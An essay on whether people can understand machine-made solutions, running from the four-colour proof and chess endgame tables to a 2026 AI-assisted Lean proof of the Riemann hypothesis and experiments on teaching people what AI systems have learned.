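In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning go through all of it and confirm it. He didn't doubt the theorem, but he argued that people knew it partly by experiment, since their evidence included the behaviour of a physical machine. In his view, either the theorem had no proof in the traditional sense, or mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof.

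Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that included a genius named Simon. Simon first gave proofs the others could follow, but later he justified some results by saying only that he had checked them. Because he had always been right, the Martians began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although people have better reasons to trust a computer.

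The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters because it lets people find out whether they have a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On his view, computers merely extend people's ability to check, as paper did. Later work mostly supports Teller on the matter of trust, since there are now excellent reasons to believe the four color theorem. In 1997 four mathematicians published a simpler version of the proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant checked in full, including the computation.

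Tymoczko's concern remains for anyone who wants to understand the proof. Gonthier's work made it more reliable but no easier to hold in mind. People understand the strategy and could, with enough patience, explain any one arrangement, but 633 separate results don't provide one overall reason why four colours are always enough.

### Chess endings and the human window

Chess programmers have produced solutions that even experts can't turn into advice. An endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every position with a few pieces left. To build one, a computer starts from every checkmate and works backwards. It marks each position from which a player can checkmate in one move, then each position where every legal move leads to one of those, and repeats these steps until it can mark no more.

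In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for nearly all endings with seven pieces, including the kings. Seven pieces can form about 424 trillion legal positions. The tables took up about 140 terabytes, or less than three bits per position. In the longest win they contain, one side has a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight, and forces mate in 549 moves. (Tournament rules would allow the defender to claim a draw long before then.)

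This win is harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample. A list of 549 moves doesn't prove the win, because the winner needs an answer to every defence. A person can easily check one entry in the table against the entries for the positions one move later, but checking them all at one a second would take 13 million years.

The moves also seem to lack any plan, and most bring no visible progress. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, played through an earlier computer-generated win of more than 200 moves and thought a grandmaster would handle such endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. The only explanation in the table for each move is that it shortens the distance to mate.

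Donald Michie, who founded AI research in Edinburgh, studied chess endings because they made this problem easy to see. A program can play them perfectly by looking up every position or by working out every move from the rules, but the first takes an enormous amount of memory and the second an enormous amount of calculation. People can do neither, so the human window lies between these extremes, where a method needs little enough of both for a person to use.

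Multiplication has the same three possibilities. Someone could find 131 × 137 by counting out 131 rows of 137 pebbles, which takes almost no memory but nearly 18,000 steps. A table of all products of three-digit numbers gives the answer in one step but has 810,000 entries. Long multiplication needs only a table of single-digit products and a few dozen steps, so a child can learn it. No one knows of an equivalent method for the 549-move win.

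Even a very short description can therefore lie outside the window. The rules of chess and the instruction to work backwards from mate fit on a few pages, and they determine every entry in the 140-terabyte endgame table. The physicist Charles Bennett called such an object logically deep, meaning that it takes a very long time to compute from its shortest descriptions.

Michie warned that industry would come to depend on such solutions. In a 1983 report on mismatches between machine representations and human concepts, he and Danny Kopec discussed a Dutch steel mill where the operators did not understand the automatic controls well enough to know when to intervene. They also discussed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where more than a hundred alarms went off and the operators misread the state of the reactor. Neither system had found a solution that people were unable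 to understand, so the cases are better evidence of bad design than of a limit on understanding. But Michie's remedy applies to both problems. He wanted designers to keep programs inside the human window even if this made them less efficient, and he later proposed judging learning programs partly by whether they could teach people what they had learned.

### Theorems with short proofs only in a stronger system

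Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a short explanation is impossible within a given set of rules. Gödel found a way to construct such cases. One example is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

Suppose the statement did have a proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols. The statement would then be false, and a step-by-step check of that proof would prove this in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the statement and its opposite, which can't happen if it is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true and has no proof that short. It does have a long proof, which consists of going through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming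 that none of them proves the statement.

The argument in the previous paragraph reaches the same conclusion in a few lines by assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can prove it consistent, and in that system the statement has a short proof.

First-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic also deals with sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic with sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 compares each system with the one below it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of n lines in the higher system but needs more than f(n) lines in the lower one. Gödel published no proof. The first publicly known proof is in Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

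In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos found an example that doesn't refer to itself. Three of its five axioms define a function f that grows extremely fast. The other two are that the number 1 has a certain property, and that if a number has it, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property too. People see this at once, since counting up from 1 eventually reaches every whole number. But a first-order proof that uses no lemmas has to reach f(5, 5) roughly one number at a time, and f(4, 4) is already a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), with 65,536 twos in it. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) says that nobody could write down such a proof in this universe.

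Boolos proved the result in about a page using second-order logic, whereas a first-order proof would be too long to fit in the universe. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested whether automated provers could find the short proof. The provers discovered the necessary lemmas once the researchers had given them suitable shorthand definitions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that a single definition, of what it means for a property to pass from each number to the next, was enough for the provers to finish in milliseconds.

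The same thing happens with simpler facts. If 101 letters go into 100 pigeonholes, some pigeonhole must get at least two. A person can prove this by counting, but in 1985 Armin Haken showed that with resolution, a basic rule of inference in automated reasoning, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of letters. So when a program produces a huge proof by cases, the length may come from the program's rules and have little to do with the theorem.

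Formal proofs are also longer than the arguments people read. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and a commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports factors of about 1,000 for some results about Turing machines. At that ratio, a million lines of code would correspond to a thousand lines of ordinary mathematics.

These results are encouraging for human understanding, because people can adopt new concepts and stronger axioms. But in any fixed system that includes ordinary arithmetic, however strong, there is no computable limit on how long the shortest proof of an n-symbol theorem can be. If there were, a program could decide whether any given statement has a proof by trying every proof up to the limit, which Alonzo Church and Turing showed to be impossible. Adding a theorem with a long proof as a new axiom would give it a one-line proof, but nobody would understand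 it any better. This argument also does not establish whether any theorem that people care about has only enormous proofs.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest explanation

Some facts have no short description in any system, because they contain no pattern. For example, there are 2^1,000,000 possible tables of a million yes-or-no entries. Fewer than one in a thousand of them can come from a computer program more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are too few such programs. For almost every table, the shortest description is therefore essentially the table itself. If a machine needed a table with no shorter description to solve a problem, people could look up and check its entries, but they would have nothing further to understand.

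This counting argument applies to tables picked at random, and useful tables are rarely random. For example, the elliptic-curve seeds looked random for 25 years, but a small program can reproduce ten of them from six clock times and a few positions in a sequence. Those ten seeds total 1,600 bits, and ordinary compression programs would not have made them noticeably shorter.

No general method can tell the two kinds of table apart. Suppose a program could calculate, for any string of digits, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But the second program could be only a hundred thousand bits long, which contradicts the claim that no program that short prints the string. So the first program can't exist. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin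 extended this argument to show that any consistent system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that any particular string lacks a shorter description.

If mathematicians already have one proof of a theorem, they could in principle find the shortest one in the same system by trying every shorter string of symbols. In practice this is hopeless, because a single page of 2,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50 can be filled in about 10^3,398 ways. The search would also miss the much shorter proofs that a stronger system might allow.

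The best reply to Tymoczko and Michie is therefore that the first solution to a problem is often far from the simplest. Mathematicians cut the four-colour proof to less than half its original number of cases and explained most of the Jacobian counterexample within days. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 may well shrink too. But people remember the successes, and nobody knows how often a long machine-made solution has a short explanation. Failing to find one, even after a very long search, doesn't prove that none exists.

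## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the work of understanding it

A group at Anthropic shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000 within five days of its release, and within two weeks mathematicians could explain parts of the argument in ordinary prose. The successive versions show roughly how intelligible the proof has become and how much work each gain in understanding took.

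### What the hypothesis means

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many primes there are below a given number. Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Gauss's method gives 78,627 primes up to a million, while the true count is 78,498.

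The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √x, where x is the number up to which primes are counted. In a standard exact form, the error is less than (√x × log x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 onwards. For primes up to a million, this bound is about 550, and the actual error is 129. For primes up to a trillion, of which there are nearly 38 billion, the bound is about 1.1 million.

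Bernhard Riemann put the matter differently, in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Leonhard Euler had already found that multiplying one factor, 1/(1 − p^−s), for each prime p gives the same value. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains why. The factor for 2 accounts for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives every number built from twos and threes, each exactly once. With all the primes included, every whole number appears once, so the function carries information about the primes.

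Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and extended the function to values of s where the sum has no total. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers. He conjectured that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the error in the estimated count of primes up to x grow roughly like x^0.6. These other zeros are symmetric around real part 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. The errors are therefore smallest if all of these zeros have real part 1/2.

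Hardly any mathematician doubted the hypothesis, and thousands of published results assume it. A certificate that the proof was correct was enough to turn many of those results into theorems straight away, without anyone having to understand the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how volunteers also combined the proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors.

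But mathematicians had hoped to learn more from a proof than that the hypothesis was true. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao said in March that they prized such problems partly because solving one would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October he still thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and might remain unsolved until 2050.

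### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, worked on the hypothesis with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. In the note he traced the argument to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method for proving a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting.

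Stepanov wanted to prove an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system, such as the hours on a clock with a prime number of hours. He built a non-zero polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over, as (x − 3)² has the root 3 twice. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a root m times, there are at most D/m solutions. With a degree of 1,000 and 20 repetitions, for example, there are at most 50. The hard part is getting many repetitions while keeping the degree low.

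Calculus can show whether a root repeats, because a repeated root is also a root of the derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3. This method doesn't apply directly to whole numbers such as 7, which have no useful derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a long chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another.

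Alpöge chose this general approach after seeing two ideas work together in a much simpler case. Claude supplied many of the later steps, including the one Alpöge thought would most astonish other mathematicians. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description at length, including his remark that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

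He was open about how little of the result he had mastered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which he warns that his account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He took that account from a machine-written summary, and he promised to learn the argument and write it up properly.

The code was even harder to follow than the note. It contained some 819,000 theorems and lemmas in about 175,000 files, with hardly any comments, and took a powerful rented computer 21 hours to compile. Certification still took only a day because volunteers could share the work and none of them had to understand the mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of people had compiled the code, and that two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Two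 of the checkers used come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

Many early news reports also gave an enormous page count for a written version that Alpöge had decided not to publish. On 23 November he admitted that the figure was a joke and apologised. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

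Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes their project, rh-trim, which mapped how the parts of the code depend on each other. The final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for that argument, and much of it was established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. The volunteers used automatic tools to remove everything the final theorems never referred to, but this cut only about 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

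Nearly all of the code was in use, though most of it turned out to be unnecessary. Similarly, a traveller who flies from Paris to Rome via Tokyo uses both flights, even though she didn't need to go to Tokyo. Cancelling either flight would strand her, so shortening the journey means finding a different route.

Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with several colleagues and Claude. They replaced defined terms with their definitions, which turned the nested files into one long, flat argument. Steps that had been far apart, even in different files, were now next to each other, so repetitions were easier to see and remove. The group then packed the shorter argument back into definitions. Some parts needed completely new reasoning, and one such change removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, another old question in number theory. Claude wrote all the code and documentation,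 and the people gave directions and suggestions.

On 25 November they released two versions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times fewer than the original, and an ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two. They wrote the other, which has about 300,000 lines, to be readable, and included a guide and extensive comments. Even without the comments, it has four times as much code as the compact version. The shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to read, which fits Michie's idea of the human window, because a very compressed argument leaves more for the reader to work out.

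Shortening the proof doesn't seem to have required Anthropic's resources. ITHome quotes a commenter who said he had finished about 70 per cent of a short version when Sernau's appeared. He said he had written 35,000 lines using a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the full proof would have been about 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30 per cent may have been the hardest.

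When Sernau's group published the new versions, they warned that no mathematician had yet read the proof in full and that no paper accompanied it. The day before, Alpöge had written that his code was "full of garbage" and that a proof of the hypothesis ought to be easy once somebody found the right way to see it. The speed of the rewriting supports his claim about the code. It is weaker evidence that a proof ought to be easy, since 76,000 lines of Lean are still a very long argument.

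### From code to ideas

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began explaining the mathematics before the short versions existed. With help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, he wrote an account that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that it was incomplete because he had not yet proved several intermediate results in a way that people could easily follow.

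Rubinstein also divided the main argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the steps connect the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 away from zero, so if it is closer than that, it must be zero. The proof constructs objects that are very highly divisible but limited in size, and this conflict leads to the bounds on the primes. Divisibility seems to correspond to repeated roots in Stepanov's method, and size to the degree.

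A reader can grasp that idea in a minute, but it leaves out how to construct the objects. Siniša Slijepčević led a group at the University of Zagreb that translated the proof into prose. He told the Croatian site srednja.hr that at least ten summaries had appeared within 24 hours of the release, but he estimated that they covered only the top 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The key construction, known as the theta tower, lay much deeper, and he said his group had to work down to it layer by layer. He thinks it contains the most valuable ideas.

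Extracting the argument from the code took several dozen AI agents four days. They shared a database and a program that coordinated their work, and mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. Slijepčević called this more a feat of engineering than of mathematics. His group had some incentive to stress how little the earlier summaries explained, but Rubinstein's unfinished draft also suggests that the outline was much easier to extract than the details.

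The translation also showed where some of the ideas came from. Slijepčević says that several key steps rely on theorems by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, although the code didn't mention them. With such links, a specialist can read the original papers and see what the theorems are for.

Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. The length of the written versions makes that plausible. One, by a project called rh-lean-roadmap, is 1,687 pages long, and another, by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, is 1,155. Reading Naskręcki's version at a page a day, a reasonable pace for difficult mathematics, would take over three years. At 40 lines a page, it has about 46,000 lines, more than half as many as the compact code, so translating the proof into language mathematicians can read has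 not made it much shorter.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published the shortest explanation so far, a six-page note called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", written with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note's main result, the fourth-power criterion. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the value at each j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that the sampled values stand in for all the numbers in between.

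Holtz proves that if the resulting total, taken up to T, grows no faster than T^(2+ε) for every positive ε, then the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero off the critical line would make the total swing above this limit. Her argument uses only mathematics known before 20 November. But she relies on the Lean proof, including the theta tower, to show that the total stays within the limit, so readers of her six pages have to take that step on trust.

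By early December, specialists understood the key elements, according to Slijepčević, but nobody was known to have worked through the whole argument without a machine's help. On 29 November, the AI company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof's method to versions of the zeta function for larger number systems. The company's code compiles, but it assumes three outside theorems, and people still have to confirm that it states them correctly. The extension also doesn't clearly show that people understand the method, because a company with capable AI can reuse a method that none of its employees could explain.

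### How other recent proofs compare

The work on the Riemann hypothesis started on the day OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the real parts of the zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. The blogger kwnorton explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that one OpenAI manuscript sets this limit at 7/8 and another at 11/12. By symmetry, a limit of 7/8 confines the zeros to a strip between 1/8 and 7/8. Ignoring logarithms, the estimate of the number of primes up to 10^24 could then be wrong by about 10^21, or about 5 per cent of the total. Under the full hypothesis, the error is nearer 10^12.

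Mathematicians could read an explanation of the proof from the beginning, because OpenAI published a 199-page AI-generated paper on it. They recognised much of it. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had toyed with, but perhaps hadn't had "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together".

Keating's three explanations correspond roughly to three advantages of machines: losing little time on failed attempts, good priors and more working memory. He was guessing at what had held people back, and we can't tell from the proof which of the three mattered most. But if he is right that the ideas were familiar, specialists could understand a result of this kind fairly soon, even though none of them had found it.

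People had also edited the manuscript with the weaker limit, 11/12, to make it easier to read. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose earlier techniques contributed to the proof, said on 22 October that he believed this version was correct. He and others had reached that view in less than three weeks, though they were still reviewing the argument and its sources.

Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". Some of these later turned out to be established theorems, such as those of Tadić and Muić. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. So far, it looks like a very large combination of known mathematics with at least one step, the chain of √X lifts, that no specialist had anticipated.

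After a machine makes a discovery, people sometimes find that the materials for it were already available. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (November 2026) re-proved Claude's August result from older papers and asked whether someone could have combined those papers' methods 26 years earlier.

A machine-made proof can also be clear to some experts and obscure to others. In early November 2026, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a large set of data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer them with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer needs. Four researchers at Stanford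 worked through the proof and explained it, but Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reportedly did not fully follow it. A field can likewise understand a human proof that most of its members couldn't explain.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had meanwhile spent almost twelve years on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. His draft runs to more than 900 pages and takes a completely different approach from Alpöge's. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and it became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement, although he said it was "in no way" ready for submission. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reproduces a New York Times report. Datta wrote on 29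 November that its logic had gaps. Mathematicians are still working through it.

Masullo presumably understands his own argument, but nobody has yet confirmed that it is correct, while anyone with a computer can confirm Alpöge's. Masullo's draft is nearly as long as some written versions of the machine-made proof, so it too may take specialists years to absorb. If it is correct, it could also offer a second explanation of why the hypothesis is true, one that a person arrived at step by step.

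### The dispute over releasing the proof

Conrad told The New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release garbled and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected more to the result itself than to how Alpöge released it. He told Quanta Magazine that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and that the proof doesn't answer it, a remark repeated in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

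Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that the goal is understanding and that mathematics is not a race, but he defended Alpöge. Hindustan Times reports that he borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari said Alpöge had found the book with the proof in it and taken it off the shelf, without pretending to have written it in the usual sense. Now that other people could read it, he said, "the work on RH can begin".

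Maynard's view falls between these. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He told The New York Times that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. He thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

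Tao has worried more about what such proofs do to the field. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said of the Riemann proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared the method to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. In September he and 24 other Fields medalists had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which made a similar complaint about AI companies. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because these problems are valuable chiefly for what people learn while trying to solve them.

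Events after 20 November support Calegari in one respect. More than a hundred volunteers worked on the code once it was public, and the groups in Waterloo and Zagreb explained more of it in two weeks than Alpöge could have alone. But Sernau and his colleagues, who worked at the same company as Alpöge, produced a documented version in only five days. Waiting about a week to release the code would have spared the volunteers much of their work. The original code also came without a licence, whereas Sernau's group allowed anyone to use and modify theirs.

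The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, so commercial motives may have influenced its timing. Alpöge called that interpretation cynical and false.

In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls proof digestion (discussed in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). This includes explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". Slijepčević also wants to find the right proof, and believes that the Riemann hypothesis has a short, elegant one. Mathematicians have several attractive partial proofs that each lack a piece or two, and he suggests looking in the machine-made proof for an idea that might fill one of the gaps.

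### How well AI explained the proof

Nearly every attempt to explain the proof used AI. Rubinstein used three companies' models, the Zagreb group used its own platform, Aleph, and Holtz wrote with ChatGPT. The visual introduction by Casey Dunn, a scientist at Yale, is largely the work of Claude Fable 5.2. The introduction starts with a sum that a reader could do by hand and builds up to the critical line, with diagrams that respond as the reader changes the numbers. Explaining the zeta function is an easy test, however, because a model can learn from generations of earlier explanations, whereas nobody had explained the theta tower before.

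The models did much better on that new material when people guided them. Alpöge thought the prose he got from Claude was too poor to publish. The Zagreb agents produced a usable text, but only with hundreds of interventions from mathematicians who could tell when the agents had lost track of the argument. The model's explanations of its arguments in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann paper also frustrated researchers. These cases come from a few weeks in one field, and nobody tested whether readers understood more afterwards, so they show only roughly how good AI is at explaining its own discoveries.

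Shortening a proof differs from explaining it partly in the feedback available. When Claude rewrote the code, Lean could confirm after every change that the proof still worked, so Claude could try a drastic simplification and drop it if it failed. No program can confirm that a paragraph explains something. Even a correct paragraph may leave out the point that would have made the rest clear, and only a reader can notice that. AI contributed heavily to the two longest written versions of the proof, and when Root.cz described them at the end of November, no independent mathematician had fully reviewed either.

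Few readers have the necessary training, and the Riemann hypothesis attracted an exceptional number of them. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". If each result took just one specialist a month to understand, the whole set would take one person almost 59 years. For most of the results, mathematicians will probably have to wait for explanations or make do with ones that AI writes.

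## Experiments on whether people can learn what a machine has found

Researchers can check whether an explanation works by testing people who have read it. Donald Michie, who described the human window, included such a test in his 1988 definition of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than if they had studied the same data alone. According to *Learning to Play*, most modern machine learning is only weak by this standard, including AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind built before AlphaZero.

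Michie's test covers much of what makes a solution intelligible, because people must apply what they have learned to new cases. But they don't have to reconstruct the reasons behind the solution.

### A rule that students could use but not find

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. They asked 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück to work out from a few examples what made a pair of substances "exothermic" in an invented branch of chemistry. One substance had to be linked to the other through a third, which gave the rule the same structure as the family relation "grandparent". A program that learns logical rules from examples had already found this rule.

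Twenty-two of the students first tried to find the rule themselves, and only one succeeded. The other 21 correctly answered an average of 1.8 out of seven questions about new cases. After reading the program's rules, they averaged 5.2. The remaining students, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.3, so most of the improvement came from the rules rather than practice.

The students could use an idea that almost none of them had been able to find, although applying a few written rules is a modest kind of understanding and everyone already knows what a grandparent is.

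### When explanations made people worse

A machine's explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. The board has three islands with three territories each, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers needed the disguise because many people already play noughts and crosses well. In three earlier trials with the ordinary game, explanations had made no consistent difference.

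The researchers selected 58 online volunteers who had scored in the middle range on a first test and split them at random into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and then learning which was right. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. Everyone then took a second test, with positions they could win in one, two or three moves.

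To win in two moves, a player makes two threats at once while leaving the opponent none. (A threat is two in a line with the third place free.) The group that saw this explained did better than the group that only practised. If explanations made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred (p = 0.028). To win in three moves, a player first makes a single threat, which the opponent has to block, that sets up two threats on the next turn. Here the performance of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.

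Ai and colleagues propose two conditions that would account for all three results. An explanation does harm if the learner has to pick out the rule from too many possible rules. It helps only if applying the rule takes less mental work than solving the problem without it. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), links the first condition to the limits of working memory and compares the idea to Michie's human window.

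The rule for winning in one move is to look for a winning move, which players do anyway, so it saves them no work. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full. People's later descriptions of their strategies suggest that the online volunteers could manage about two clauses, and a separate group of students about four. Someone who remembers only part of a long rule may follow that part and play worse than they would have without the rule.

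The evidence for these conditions is limited. The researchers used the experiment's results to estimate how many clauses people could manage, then used that limit to explain the same results. They also tested three kinds of position, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking result by chance. A standard correction for this would leave the harmful effect statistically significant but not the helpful one. A comparison among nine of the students was too small to show any clear effect.

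### How researchers extracted new ideas from AlphaZero

Both of these experiments used rules that a program had written out, whereas AlphaZero has only its network and its search. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in the network that people might not know, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

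The network turns each position into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and one of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers. They defined a concept as a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step. For example, if AlphaZero chose a line because it gained space, weights that measured space would meet this requirement. For ideas that AlphaZero avoided, the chosen line had to score lower. Many sets of weights could meet these requirements, so the researchers picked the set with the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the weights zero.

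They tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that weights for recognising particular pieces worked on 95 to 99 per cent of new examples, depending on the layer. Weights for the features that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions worked on about 75 per cent.

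To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then kept only the candidate concepts that they could teach to a student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than a fifth of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student learned much faster from these positions than from random ones from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

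The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent ways and the human ones in 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. That removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving fewer than 18 of every thousand original candidates.

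A concept that passes this filter is rare in AlphaZero's representations of human games, but a grandmaster might know it and seldom get to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, three of whom have been world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without a verbal explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not reveal which result belonged to which player.

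| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
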